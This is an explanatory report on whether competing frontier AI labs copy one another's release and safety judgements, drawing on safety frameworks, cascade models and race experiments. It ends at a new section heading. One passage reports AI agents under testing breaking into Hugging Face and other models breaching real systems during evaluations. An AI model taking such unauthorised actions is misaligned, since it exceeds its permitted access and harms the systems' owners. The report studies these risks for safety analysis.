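# Do competing AI labs copy one another's safety judgements? Herding in release decisions

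## How labs decide on a release and what they can see of one another

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each lab largely decides for itself whether a new model is safe enough to release. When it decides, competitors' models are already on the market, usually with a published account of how the competitor tested them. Mutual observation means that competitors watch one another's decisions and use them when making their own.

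If a lab becomes less cautious because a competitor has already released a model, the competitor's mistake can spread to other labs, and several safety reviews then provide little more assurance than one. But labs can also agree because their models are similar and the judgement is correct. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two cases apart.

### From test to sign-off

A lab makes release decisions under its safety framework, a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it must do when it finds them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had such a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

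Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for each kind of danger. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering itself once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs them during development, and it must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

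The lab runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and uses the results as evidence when deciding whether to release it. METR notes that Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices and also scored the model on a public set of biology questions.

Test results rarely settle whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to meet Californian and European law, describes its tests as proxies. A low score can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools and techniques may later draw out more. This somewhat weakens the value of a low score as evidence that a model is below a threshold. To allow for this uncertainty, OpenAI uses safety margins,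 outside experts and a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. That leaves it a good deal of discretion, and a rival's example could influence how it uses that discretion.

OpenAI used the discretion cautiously in August 2026. It could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A Critical rating does not forbid a release, but it can limit who gets the model. In November OpenAI gave that rating to another model, GPT-6 Cyber, and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

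The lab next considers its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several for chemical and biological weapons, including automatic filters, access controls for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways round the protections, and security controls. The lab then assesses how much risk remains with these in place, and somebody has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

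*Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership can reject the advice. A board committee oversees major releases and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay one until the company has resolved its safety concerns. By November 2026 the company had added earlier checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model passes from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

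At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They need explicit approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the case for going ahead leans heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds relatively little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. Rivals' conduct is then openly part of the reasoning, as it is under OpenAI's competitor clause, which lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones.

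When a lab releases a model, it publishes a system card describing its testing and safeguards. Anthropic also issues a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks.

### What a rival can and cannot observe

Release dates and system cards are public. Revisions to safety frameworks are also easy to follow. Anthropic, for example, keeps a dated log, which shows five new versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Labs also read one another's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes to its own framework that its paired reports parallel Anthropic's policy and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

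A rival can also test a released model, as any customer can, and compare the results with the system card. This works less well for a model like GPT-6 Cyber, which only selected customers can use. People who change employer also bring knowledge of how their old company tests and debates its models. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative, recounts that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, left OpenAI to found a more safety-focused company. But such knowledge goes out of date, and it is no substitute for seeing the file on a particular model.

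Much of that file stays inside the lab. Anthropic may redact its Risk Reports to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to withhold information that someone could use to cause harm. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists, and it shares the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. Competitors get only the public version.

Internal dissent is even harder to see. Anthropic's staff comment on a draft Risk Report and look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. Their comments go to the chief executive, then to the board and the Trust, but the policy doesn't commit the company to publishing them. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, though the public may not hear about it. Disagreement among staff rarely becomes public, but some did in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US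 government to support international tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes widely differing comments from people who signed, including a Google employee who thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. If people who signed the same short statement disagree this much, there is probably some disagreement behind release decisions that look unanimous too.

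Some safeguards leave no trace in a model's behaviour, so a competitor cannot tell whether they are in place by questioning the public model. OpenAI, for example, lists encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), logging of staff access and screening of personnel. In its November account, it also said it believes in training frontier models without live internet access.

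OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that they lack information about other labs. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". OpenAI had a reason to stress this, because it was arguing for shared standards at the time. Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence because it weakens the company's own promises. Its policy contains commitments that depend on what competitors do, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether those commitments apply.

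So a lab can see what its rivals decide more clearly than why. Economists assume the same in their model of the information cascade, in which each decider rationally follows earlier choices and ignores its own private evidence. Releases are also easier to see than delays. A release is public, but a lab that quietly delays a model because of a worrying result may leave no visible sign. OpenAI did announce that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it didn't have to. A lab that learns from its rivals' visible choices will therefore see a disproportionate number of "safe" judgements.

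### Five reasons why labs might agree

A lab herds when it follows other labs' decisions but would have chosen differently on its own evidence alone. This can be reasonable, since a competent rival's decision to release is some evidence that releasing is safe. In reputational herding, a lab copies others even if it doubts their judgement, because a mistake would damage its reputation less if other labs had made it too.

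The simplest alternative explanation to herding is that the labs have the same evidence. Their models may really be alike, and careful people who test them separately may reach the same correct answer. The distinction is less clear when one lab relies on another's published results. Lab B gains evidence if it reads Lab A's test data and checks that the results hold for its own model, but it is herding if it goes ahead only because Lab A did.

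Labs may also agree because they use the same tests or suppliers. This is a common cause: a shared source that makes judgements agree without anyone copying. Written rules can also have a common cause. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a public-domain template with sample wording and blanks to fill in. Two companies that started from it would produce similar rules even if neither had seen the other's.

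Laws and deadlines can have the same effect. METR based its template mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the template always includes four risks for assessment: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework covers the same four risks, but OpenAI wrote it to satisfy that code and a Californian statute, so the match is weak evidence that OpenAI copied anybody.

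The remaining possibility is explicit agreement. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and some of the similarity in what they did next comes from keeping that promise. Agreements about the timing of releases are legally riskier. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that American antitrust law may treat a joint slowdown as a pact between competitors to restrict output. Because of this risk, Amodei asked in September 2026 for a waiver that would let labs discuss limits on the pace of development, as Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. The risk makes secret agreement on releases less likely, but it also means any such agreement would be well hidden.

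### Shared blind spots

A shared blind spot is a risk that all the labs miss. The term doesn't cover risks that they see and accept. A lab that releases a model it believes to be dangerous, on the grounds that rivals' models are just as dangerous, may be making a bad decision, but it has seen the risk. Gaps that the labs know about don't count either. For example, OpenAI openly calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory.

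How much a second lab's review adds depends on why the two labs agree. Suppose each lab, judging alone, would miss a flaw one time in ten. If their reviews are independent, both miss it one time in a hundred. If the second lab follows the first, both miss it one time in ten, and the second review adds nothing. The figure is the same if neither lab copies but both rely on the same test, which misses the flaw one time in ten. Herding is therefore only one reason two labs might miss the same flaw, and eliminating it would leave the others in place.

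Blind spots are hard to document in advance and tend to come to light through accidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Both labs had apparently overlooked the same kind of failure. This is a good candidate for a shared blind spot, but the evidence covers only two labs and gives no sign that either copied the other.

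### An invented case: two releases a month apart

On 1 March, Lab A releases a model. Its system card places the model below the threshold for helping novices make biological weapons. On 1 April, Lab B releases a model of similar ability with the same finding. Each row below describes one way the two decisions could have come about.

| Explanation | What happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
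| Herding | Lab B's trial came out close to the threshold and its staff wanted a longer one. After Lab A's release, the leadership decided that the first trial would do. | Advice from February against release, and no new test result before the approval in March |
| Same evidence | Each lab ran its own trial, with different novices and tasks, and found that its model gave little help. | Advice in favour of release from before 1 March; a fresh independent trial that confirms both findings |
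| Same test or supplier | Both labs bought a question set from one contractor, who had left out the laboratory troubleshooting at which both models excel. | A test from another source that puts both models over the threshold |
| Same law or deadline | Both labs took their threshold from one legal code and wanted to release before a new reporting duty began on 15 April. | A lab outside the law's reach that draws the line elsewhere and keeps a different timetable |
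| Explicit agreement | In January the labs settled on a common threshold and on releasing no earlier than March. | Messages or minutes; a lab that was ready in February and waited |

Lab B's view on the last day of February would be the most useful evidence. If its advisers had already recommended release, Lab A's decision cannot have persuaded them, unless they had heard of it beforehand. It would also help to see how Lab B responds to a reversal, such as Lab A withdrawing its model in May. Lab B is probably copying Lab A if it withdraws its own model the next day without running a test, but it is responding to evidence if it tests again first and acts on the result.

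Almost all of this is in the labs' private files. An outsider has only two release dates and two system cards, which are consistent with every row of the table. Even close dates mean little, since companies that release several models a year will often release within a month of each other by chance. An outsider can run a different test on both public models, which would help expose a faulty shared test but would not show why either lab had trusted it.

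The explanations can also combine. Lab B may have bought the contractor's question set because it knew Lab A used it. In that case, Lab B copied Lab A when it chose its test, a year before the release. An investigator who examined only the decision in March would find Lab B following its own evidence.

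## Herding models and the experiments that test them

A lab can reason correctly from what it sees, copy its rivals, and end up wrong along with all of them. Two papers showed in 1992 how this kind of herding can happen. One of them, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), gives the example of a hundred people who arrive one at a time at a pair of unfamiliar restaurants.

A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B. General opinion gives A a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first and goes to A. The second person can infer that tip. It cancels out her own tip for B, so she follows general opinion and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons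 in the same way. All hundred end up at A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

Everyone here makes the best choice they can for themselves, but the second person's choice hides her tip from the people behind her. If she had followed her tip, the third person would have chosen B, and so would everyone after that. Banerjee calls this the herd externality.

### A cascade among five labs

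*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a herding model in which the chance of a collective mistake is easy to calculate. The model is general but applies readily to AI labs. Suppose that, before any testing, a new type of AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe to release. The labs decide one after another. Each runs its own evaluation, which gives the right answer 70% of the time, and sees earlier labs' decisions but not their evaluation results. A lab releases if it thinks the AI model is more likely safe than not, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

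Lab A has only its own evaluation, so it acts on the result, and everybody can infer that result from its decision. Lab B has two results, its own and Lab A's. If they agree, Lab B does what Lab A did. If they disagree, they cancel out and Lab B tosses a coin.

If Labs A and B made opposite decisions, their evaluations must have disagreed, and Lab C is in the same position Lab A was in. If both released, Lab C knows that Lab A's evaluation came out "safe" and that Lab B's probably did too. Even if its own evaluation comes out "unsafe", Lab C should still put the chance that the model is safe at about 57%. It therefore releases regardless of its own result, which starts an information cascade. Lab C's release reveals nothing about its evidence, so Lab D faces the same problem and makes the same choice, as does every lab after it.

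If the model is unsafe, the first two evaluations are both wrong 9% of the time. In another 10.5% of cases, Lab A's evaluation is wrong and Lab B's is right, but Lab B follows Lab A because of the coin toss. A wrong cascade therefore starts with Lab C 19.5% of the time. A correct cascade starts 59.5% of the time, and in the remaining 21% the first two labs split and the process begins again. Over a long sequence, the chance of settling on the wrong answer is 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or about 24.7%. For evaluations of any accuracy *p*, the formula is (2 − *p*)(1 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. It gives about 37% for evaluations that are 60% accurate and 6% for those that are 90% accurate.

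The table compares five labs that decide in turn with five that never see one another's decisions.

| | Independent decisions | Decisions in turn |
|---|---|---|
| All five labs wrong | 0.24% | 19.5% |
| At least three labs wrong | 16.3% | 24.9% |
| Lab E wrong | 30% | 24.9% |

The last row shows why a sensible lab would copy the others, since Lab E makes fewer mistakes by watching them than it would alone. The majority does somewhat worse than under independence. The chance that every lab is wrong, in the top row, rises much more, by about eightyfold. Mutual observation mostly removes the dissenter, which is the lab most needed when the question is whether anybody notices a danger.

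Adding more labs does not solve this if they see only one another's decisions. The error rate stays near 24.7%, because everyone in a cascade relies on the evidence of a few early labs. If eleven labs instead pooled their raw results and went with the majority, they would be wrong 7.8% of the time, and that rate would keep falling as more joined.

Banerjee's formal model is arguably closer to the problem of shared blind spots. In it, people choose from a range of options, only one of which is right, and each person may or may not have a clue to which. In a large enough population, somebody will find the right option if people choose independently, but if they watch one another, there is some chance that nobody will, however large the population. Labs deciding where to look for dangers have a similar problem, because it could happen that they all examine the same few dangers and none of them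 looks at the one that matters. A yes-or-no model leaves out that possibility.

### What can break a cascade

In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. The first two adopters may have had only one favourable result and one lucky coin toss between them, and the thousands who follow add no information. A single public signal can therefore break a cascade, even if it is slightly weaker than the evidence each decider holds privately. Bikhchandani and colleagues simulate sequences of a thousand deciders whose private signals are right 75% of the time. Without public information, 81% of sequences end in the correct cascade. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand decisions, and to 98% with an average of ten.

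This is a good argument for publishing independent test results on models that several labs have already released. But a weak public signal that arrives before the first decision can leave some people worse off. It may sway the first decider so much that the decision reveals little private evidence, and the second decider then loses more information than the signal provided. A rough public benchmark published just before a round of releases could have this effect.

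The fragility also helps distinguish a cascade from other kinds of conformity. People may conform because others punish deviants, because they gain from doing what everyone else does, or because they like to fit in. Conformity of these kinds usually gets harder to stop as it grows, whereas a cascade does not. If several labs changed course after one credible outside test, that would suggest they had been relying on one another's judgement. Competition would be a better explanation if they all accepted the test and carried on.

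### Which assumptions the labs break

Labs see one another's decisions and, through system cards, some of the evidence behind them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares settings where everyone can see all earlier evidence with settings where everyone sees only earlier decisions. In the first case, beliefs converge on the truth and people eventually behave alike because they are right, while in the second, learning stops as soon as a cascade begins. Labs are somewhere in between, and closer to the first case when they publish detailed results.

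A lab can also choose something between releasing a model fully and withholding it, such as restricting it to vetted customers, strengthening its filters or waiting a month. The more options it has, the more its choice reveals about the evidence behind it. According to a footnote in the 1992 paper, people who choose from a continuous range of actions generally converge on the right one. Staged releases should therefore make cascades less likely, provided that rivals pay attention to the stages and not just to the fact that a release happened.

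Other departures from the models make things worse. Both 1992 models fix the order of decisions and allow nobody to wait, but real labs choose their timing, and each has some reason to let another go first. Bikhchandani and colleagues think that the best-informed decider will often move first, because it has the least to gain from waiting. In their model, this starts a cascade at once. If Lab A's evaluations are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Lab B and all the rest defer to Lab A, and the whole industry is wrong 29% of the time. It would be better for the least accurate lab to go first, though Bikhchandani and colleagues find it hard to imagine how that would happen by itself.

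The models also assume that each decider's evidence is independent. This assumption fails when labs share tests, so the real figure without herding would be higher than 0.24%.

Lab C releases at 57% confidence, which would be reckless for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Requiring more confidence changes the direction of cascades but does not eliminate them. In the general version of the herding model, they occur however harmful a mistake would be, as long as some outcomes are good enough to justify release. If every lab in the example required 90% confidence, Lab A would hold back even after a favourable evaluation, its decision would reveal nothing, and no lab would ever release. Labs do release models, so either their evidence is much better than in the example, or they start out more optimistic, or they require less confidence.

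Labs also evaluate different AI models. Lab A's decision is evidence mainly about Lab A's model, so Lab B should discount it to the extent that its own model differs. The theory's justification for herding doesn't apply to a lab that copies without making this discount.

Finally, nobody in these models finds out how earlier decisions turned out, but labs do, at least partly. If a released AI model regularly gives dangerous advice, users will probably notice within weeks, and the next lab can learn from it. A few months without incident provide much less evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. So the cascade model best fits rare and severe risks, which are the ones safety frameworks mostly cover.

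### Copying to protect a reputation

Reputational herding, unlike a cascade, doesn't require a lab to think that the others are probably right. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) developed the idea in *Herd Behavior and Investment* to describe managers who want investors and employers to think they are capable. Banerjee says the main difference from his own model is that these managers are rewarded for convincing someone else that they are right, while the people in his model just live with the results of their choices.

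The mechanism depends on capable people tending to see the same thing. Suppose outsiders believe that half of all labs are competent judges of safety. Competent labs all reach the same finding, which is right 80% of the time. An incompetent lab's finding is right half the time, and no lab knows whether it is competent. Once the truth comes out, outsiders judge how likely Lab B is to be competent, assuming that each lab acted on its own finding.

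| Lab B's decision | Chance that Lab B is competent |
|---|---|
| Right, like Lab A | 65% |
| Right, unlike Lab A | 53% |
| Wrong, like Lab A | 46% |
| Wrong, unlike Lab A | 13% |

Now suppose Lab A has released and Lab B's finding points the other way. The two findings offset each other, so Lab B thinks release is as likely to be safe as unsafe. It can expect outsiders to put its competence at about 56% on average if it releases too, but 33% if it holds back. A lab that cares only about its reputation will therefore release, even though Lab A's decision hasn't convinced it that release is more likely to be safe than unsafe.

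Outsiders may realise that Lab B would have copied Lab A in any case. Agreement then doesn't raise their estimate, which stays at 50%. That is still better for Lab B than 33%, so it has no reason to stop copying.

The problem may be more lopsided for labs than in the example, which assumes that the truth always comes out. A lab that wrongly releases a dangerous model may face a public disaster. If it wrongly delays a safe one, it loses customers, and if it rightly delays a dangerous one but rivals release theirs without an accident, it looks just as mistaken. A lab that delays alone is proved right only if another lab has a visible accident.

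Reputational herding is particularly relevant to an industry with few companies because it can occur with just two deciders. In Banerjee's model, by contrast, two people who watch each other do as well as the situation allows. Reputational herding can also keep bad rules in place. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Zwiebel in which managers stick to inferior industry standards because their employers judge them against their peers. But a lab that copies for the sake of its reputation behaves the same in public as one that has joined a cascade. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001) face the same problem with investors in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, which sets out to compare how well the rival theories explain the evidence.

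### What people do in cascade experiments

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with students. The experimenters rolled a die to choose one of two urns. In the basic version, two-thirds of the balls in one urn had one label, and two-thirds in the other had a different label. Six students took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and guessing aloud which urn it came from. A correct guess earned two dollars. Across this version and one with a less even mix of balls, cascades formed in 87 of the 122 rounds in which the draws made one possible. Some cascades settled on the wrong urn because the first students drew misleading balls and later students followed their guesses.

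The experiment shows that ordinary people can reason their way into a cascade even when nobody rewards conformity. But Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments of this kind and found that people follow others too little. He used the actual results to work out when a player would have earned more by going against their own evidence. In those situations, players earned only 53% of what they could have, which is barely better than guessing. On average, they overrode their own evidence only when the odds were at least two to one that it was wrong, whereas a payoff-maximising player would have done so as soon as the odds passed even.

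Stubbornness of this kind is bad for the individual but good for those who decide later, because a person who acts on private evidence reveals it. Suppose that, in the five-lab example, a lab with evenly balanced evidence follows its own evaluation instead of tossing a coin. The chance that a long sequence settles on the wrong answer falls from 24.7% to 15.5%. The chance that all five labs are wrong falls from 19.5% to 9%, which is still nearly forty times the figure for independent labs. The 24.7% figure depends heavily on what people do when they are undecided, and Weizsäcker's evidence suggests that assuming a coin toss is too pessimistic for individuals.

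### Does seeing others' estimates make a group worse?

Safety judgements often involve estimating how large a risk is, and labs can revise them. Two well-known experiments test a situation closer to this, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Swiss geography and crime. The students worked in groups of twelve and answered each question five times, earning money for accuracy. Between rounds they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's answers, depending on the question. When students saw what others thought, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the collective answer did not become significantly more accurate. The truth was also more likely to lie at the edge of the group's range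 of answers, or outside it, so the range would have misled anyone consulting the group.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, replied with an online experiment on 1,360 people in groups of 40. In some groups, everyone saw the answers of the same number of neighbours. The average answer in these groups became more accurate, largely because people whose first answers were good changed them less than people whose first answers were bad. In other groups, everyone could see one central person's answer. These groups moved towards that answer, and whether they became more accurate depended on whether it was on the same side of the group's average as the correct answer.

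The results conflict less than the titles suggest. In both experiments people became more alike, but whether they also became more accurate depended on who influenced whom. A system in which everyone watches a single leader is risky. If most labs follow one company they regard as the most careful, they are in the same position as the centralised groups.

Becker and colleagues' result is only partly reassuring because it concerns the group's average. An average is useful for estimating the length of a border, but for a neglected danger, it may matter more whether one lab estimates the risk to be high enough to stop and investigate. The group's average could become more accurate even as its only worried member stops worrying.

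### When a rival's release changes the stakes

The experiments so far leave out competition. In the urn game, one player guessing first does not reduce what the others earn. A frontier lab may lose customers if a rival releases first, so it could follow the rival even if it learned nothing about safety from the release.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two companies that can either release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. The first to release gains a larger market share. A release also reveals whether the system is safe, and because the two systems are similar, the rival learns something about its own. A company can withdraw a released system that proves unsafe.

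This gives a company reasons both to hurry and to wait. If the advantage of being first is large, both companies may release too early, which the paper calls a race to the bottom. This is more likely when their systems are similar, because similar systems are more likely to both be safe, and an early release takes the most business from the rival when both are safe. But if private testing is poor and a rival's release would reveal a lot, each company may prefer to let the other take the risk. For some values the model has more than one stable outcome, and a company releases early only because it expects the other to do so. The paper calls this a race driven by fear of missing out.

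In this model, a rival's release can therefore push a lab towards release or towards delay. But the model relies on the assumptions that the market learns within one period whether a system is safe and that withdrawing the system stops further harm. These assumptions don't hold for an AI system that leaks or for a danger that takes years to appear. In those cases, a lab that waits to see how its rival's release turns out could wait a long time and learn little.

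### An experimental AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to a competitor's risk-taking. It paired online volunteers as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against 1 if the rival played Safe and 2 against 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the players split them if they were level.

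At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Against a rival who always played Safe, choosing Unsafe in one round out of nine gave a player enough of a lead to win the whole prize instead of half of it. Even with the 90% maximum, this carried only a 10% risk of a setback.

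Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but the amount of Unsafe play was practically the same. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate set of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

The experimenters added the 10% condition later, after seeing that players behaved differently from what the original model predicted. Unsafe play differed between this condition and the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to one caption, players took more risks at the higher maximums, while the regression estimates and the discussion suggest they took fewer.

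The main results come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 for a player who had previously chosen Safe and was in an average position. The effect appears in every version of the main regression that includes the rival's last move. It is weaker in the originally planned type of analysis, which allows each pair its own baseline level of risk-taking, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). That test may be too strict, because the players were strangers and any baseline a pair shared probably came from playing each other.

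The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had last chosen Safe, being a step further ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was significant in only one of the two full models (*p* = 0.048 and *p* = 0.113). Among players who had last chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The data fit the explanation that people respond to what a rival does at least as well as the explanation that they respond to their place in the race.

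Together, the measured factors explain only a small part of the variation in what people chose. According to the paper, these are associations, because each decision depends on the whole history of the race. An evolutionary model in which players adopt strategies that earn more reproduced the general pattern, but the best fit required very weak selection and a good deal of random change. With stronger selection, the same model predicts 98% Unsafe play at the 60% maximum and about 2% at the 90% maximum, according to a later study of the same game. Human players behaved almost the same at both maximums.

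Both players in this game know the formula for the risk, so neither can learn anything about the danger from the other's choice. A player who copies an Unsafe move may be trying to keep up, or retaliating. The experiment therefore supports a different explanation of convergence from the cascade. Labs might lower their standards together while fully aware of the risk. A competitor clause permits this, and a policy that improved everyone's information would not do much about it.

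Earlier simulations suggest that the pattern of connections matters here too. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) modelled a related race on networks of up to 1,024 simulated developers. Unsafe play was much less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few, and the paper concludes that a regulator might influence everybody through the well-connected minority. Becker and colleagues, however, found that central figures made a group's accuracy depend on one person. A dominant lab may therefore be good at spreading a safety practice even if its example is a poor guide to whether the practice works.

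### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83% and humans 56%. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next. It barely helped predict the choices of GPT-5-nano, which were more closely related to the model's position in the race.

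This is weak evidence about whether the human result is right. Pham and colleagues recalculated the human regression from the public data and got almost identical numbers, which makes an arithmetic error unlikely, but they recruited no new people. The models' behaviour also depended heavily on instructions. Telling a model to be more or less tolerant of risk changed its rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

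It isn't clear that all seven models understood the game. The paper reports a detailed comprehension test of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The paper states that the game doesn't represent the full structure of frontier labs, and that the findings apply only to the models and prompts tested.

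### Warnings that rivals do not believe

In the cascade model, labs would avoid most collective mistakes if they shared their evidence. This assumes they believe one another. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, drops that assumption. In its model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

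A lab might gain if its warning slows a rival down, so the rival has reason to suspect exaggeration. Disclosing only the most alarming evidence makes this suspicion worse. The model also includes what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which labs set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race, and even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. A warning is most credible when the rival is already close to being able to verify it.

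This is a problem for anyone who hopes that one alert lab will protect the rest. A warning is most valuable when only one lab has noticed the danger, but that is also when the others are least able to check it. A shared blind spot could therefore persist even after one lab discovers the risk. Outside verification would help more than exchanging results alone, because rivals would not have to rely only on a competitor's word.

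The model also suggests that labs will treat "safe" and "dangerous" judgements differently. A rival's release is hard to fake, because the rival has to put its own product on the market. A warning requires no such commitment, and a rival may issue one to persuade others to wait. Labs might therefore copy releases fairly readily and ignore warnings, which would push the industry towards optimism even if each lab's private evidence were unbiased.

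An actual accident may not change this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A limited disaster makes the players more worried, but it does little to slow them down unless it also changes what they stand to gain or lose, for instance by prompting governments to impose liability. It can even speed up the race if a player believes its own chances are better than its rival's. In both models, evidence of danger can fail to produce caution, either because labs distrust it, as in the early-warning model, or because they accept it and carry on, as in this one. Both models are theoretical, and neither estimates how often real labs behave this way.

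### From volunteers to companies

Experiments with students and online volunteers can show that a mechanism is possible. An experimenter can give people evidence of known quality, control what they see of others, and rule out explanations that would be too entangled to separate in a real release decision. But the numbers from these experiments shouldn't be applied to labs. Anderson and Holt's results don't imply that 71% of opportunities for a cascade among labs will produce one.

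Experts also follow others, though they may do so differently from students. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment by Alevy, Haigh and List in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' incorrect choices over their own evidence. The professionals were better than students at judging how informative other people's choices were. The survey also describes patients who turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. High stakes therefore don't guarantee that people will stop relying on others, and fear of making a mistake might make them do it more.

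The AI race experiment differs from the industry in ways that could make labs either less or more careful than its volunteers. A setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident can harm the public. A lab bears only part of that harm, so it has less reason to be careful than the volunteers had. But labs also have regulators and reputations to worry about, while the volunteers were anonymous and met only once. After every round, the volunteers also saw their rival's latest choice, accumulated risk and exact position. Labs see much less, and they see it late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of the race, assumes that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. A lab in that position may respond to what it imagines its rivals are doing, which none of these experiments tested.

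The biggest difference between the urn experiments and a frontier lab is that the lab divides the task between different people. In the experiments, whoever drew the ball also made the guess, and people trusted their own draw too much. At a lab, one group runs the evaluations and senior executives decide whether to release. The executives read about the evaluations in a report, but they follow competitors' releases at first hand. The stubbornness that limited herding among Weizsäcker's players may therefore be strong in the evaluation team and much weaker in the executives.

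## Newsrooms that watch one another

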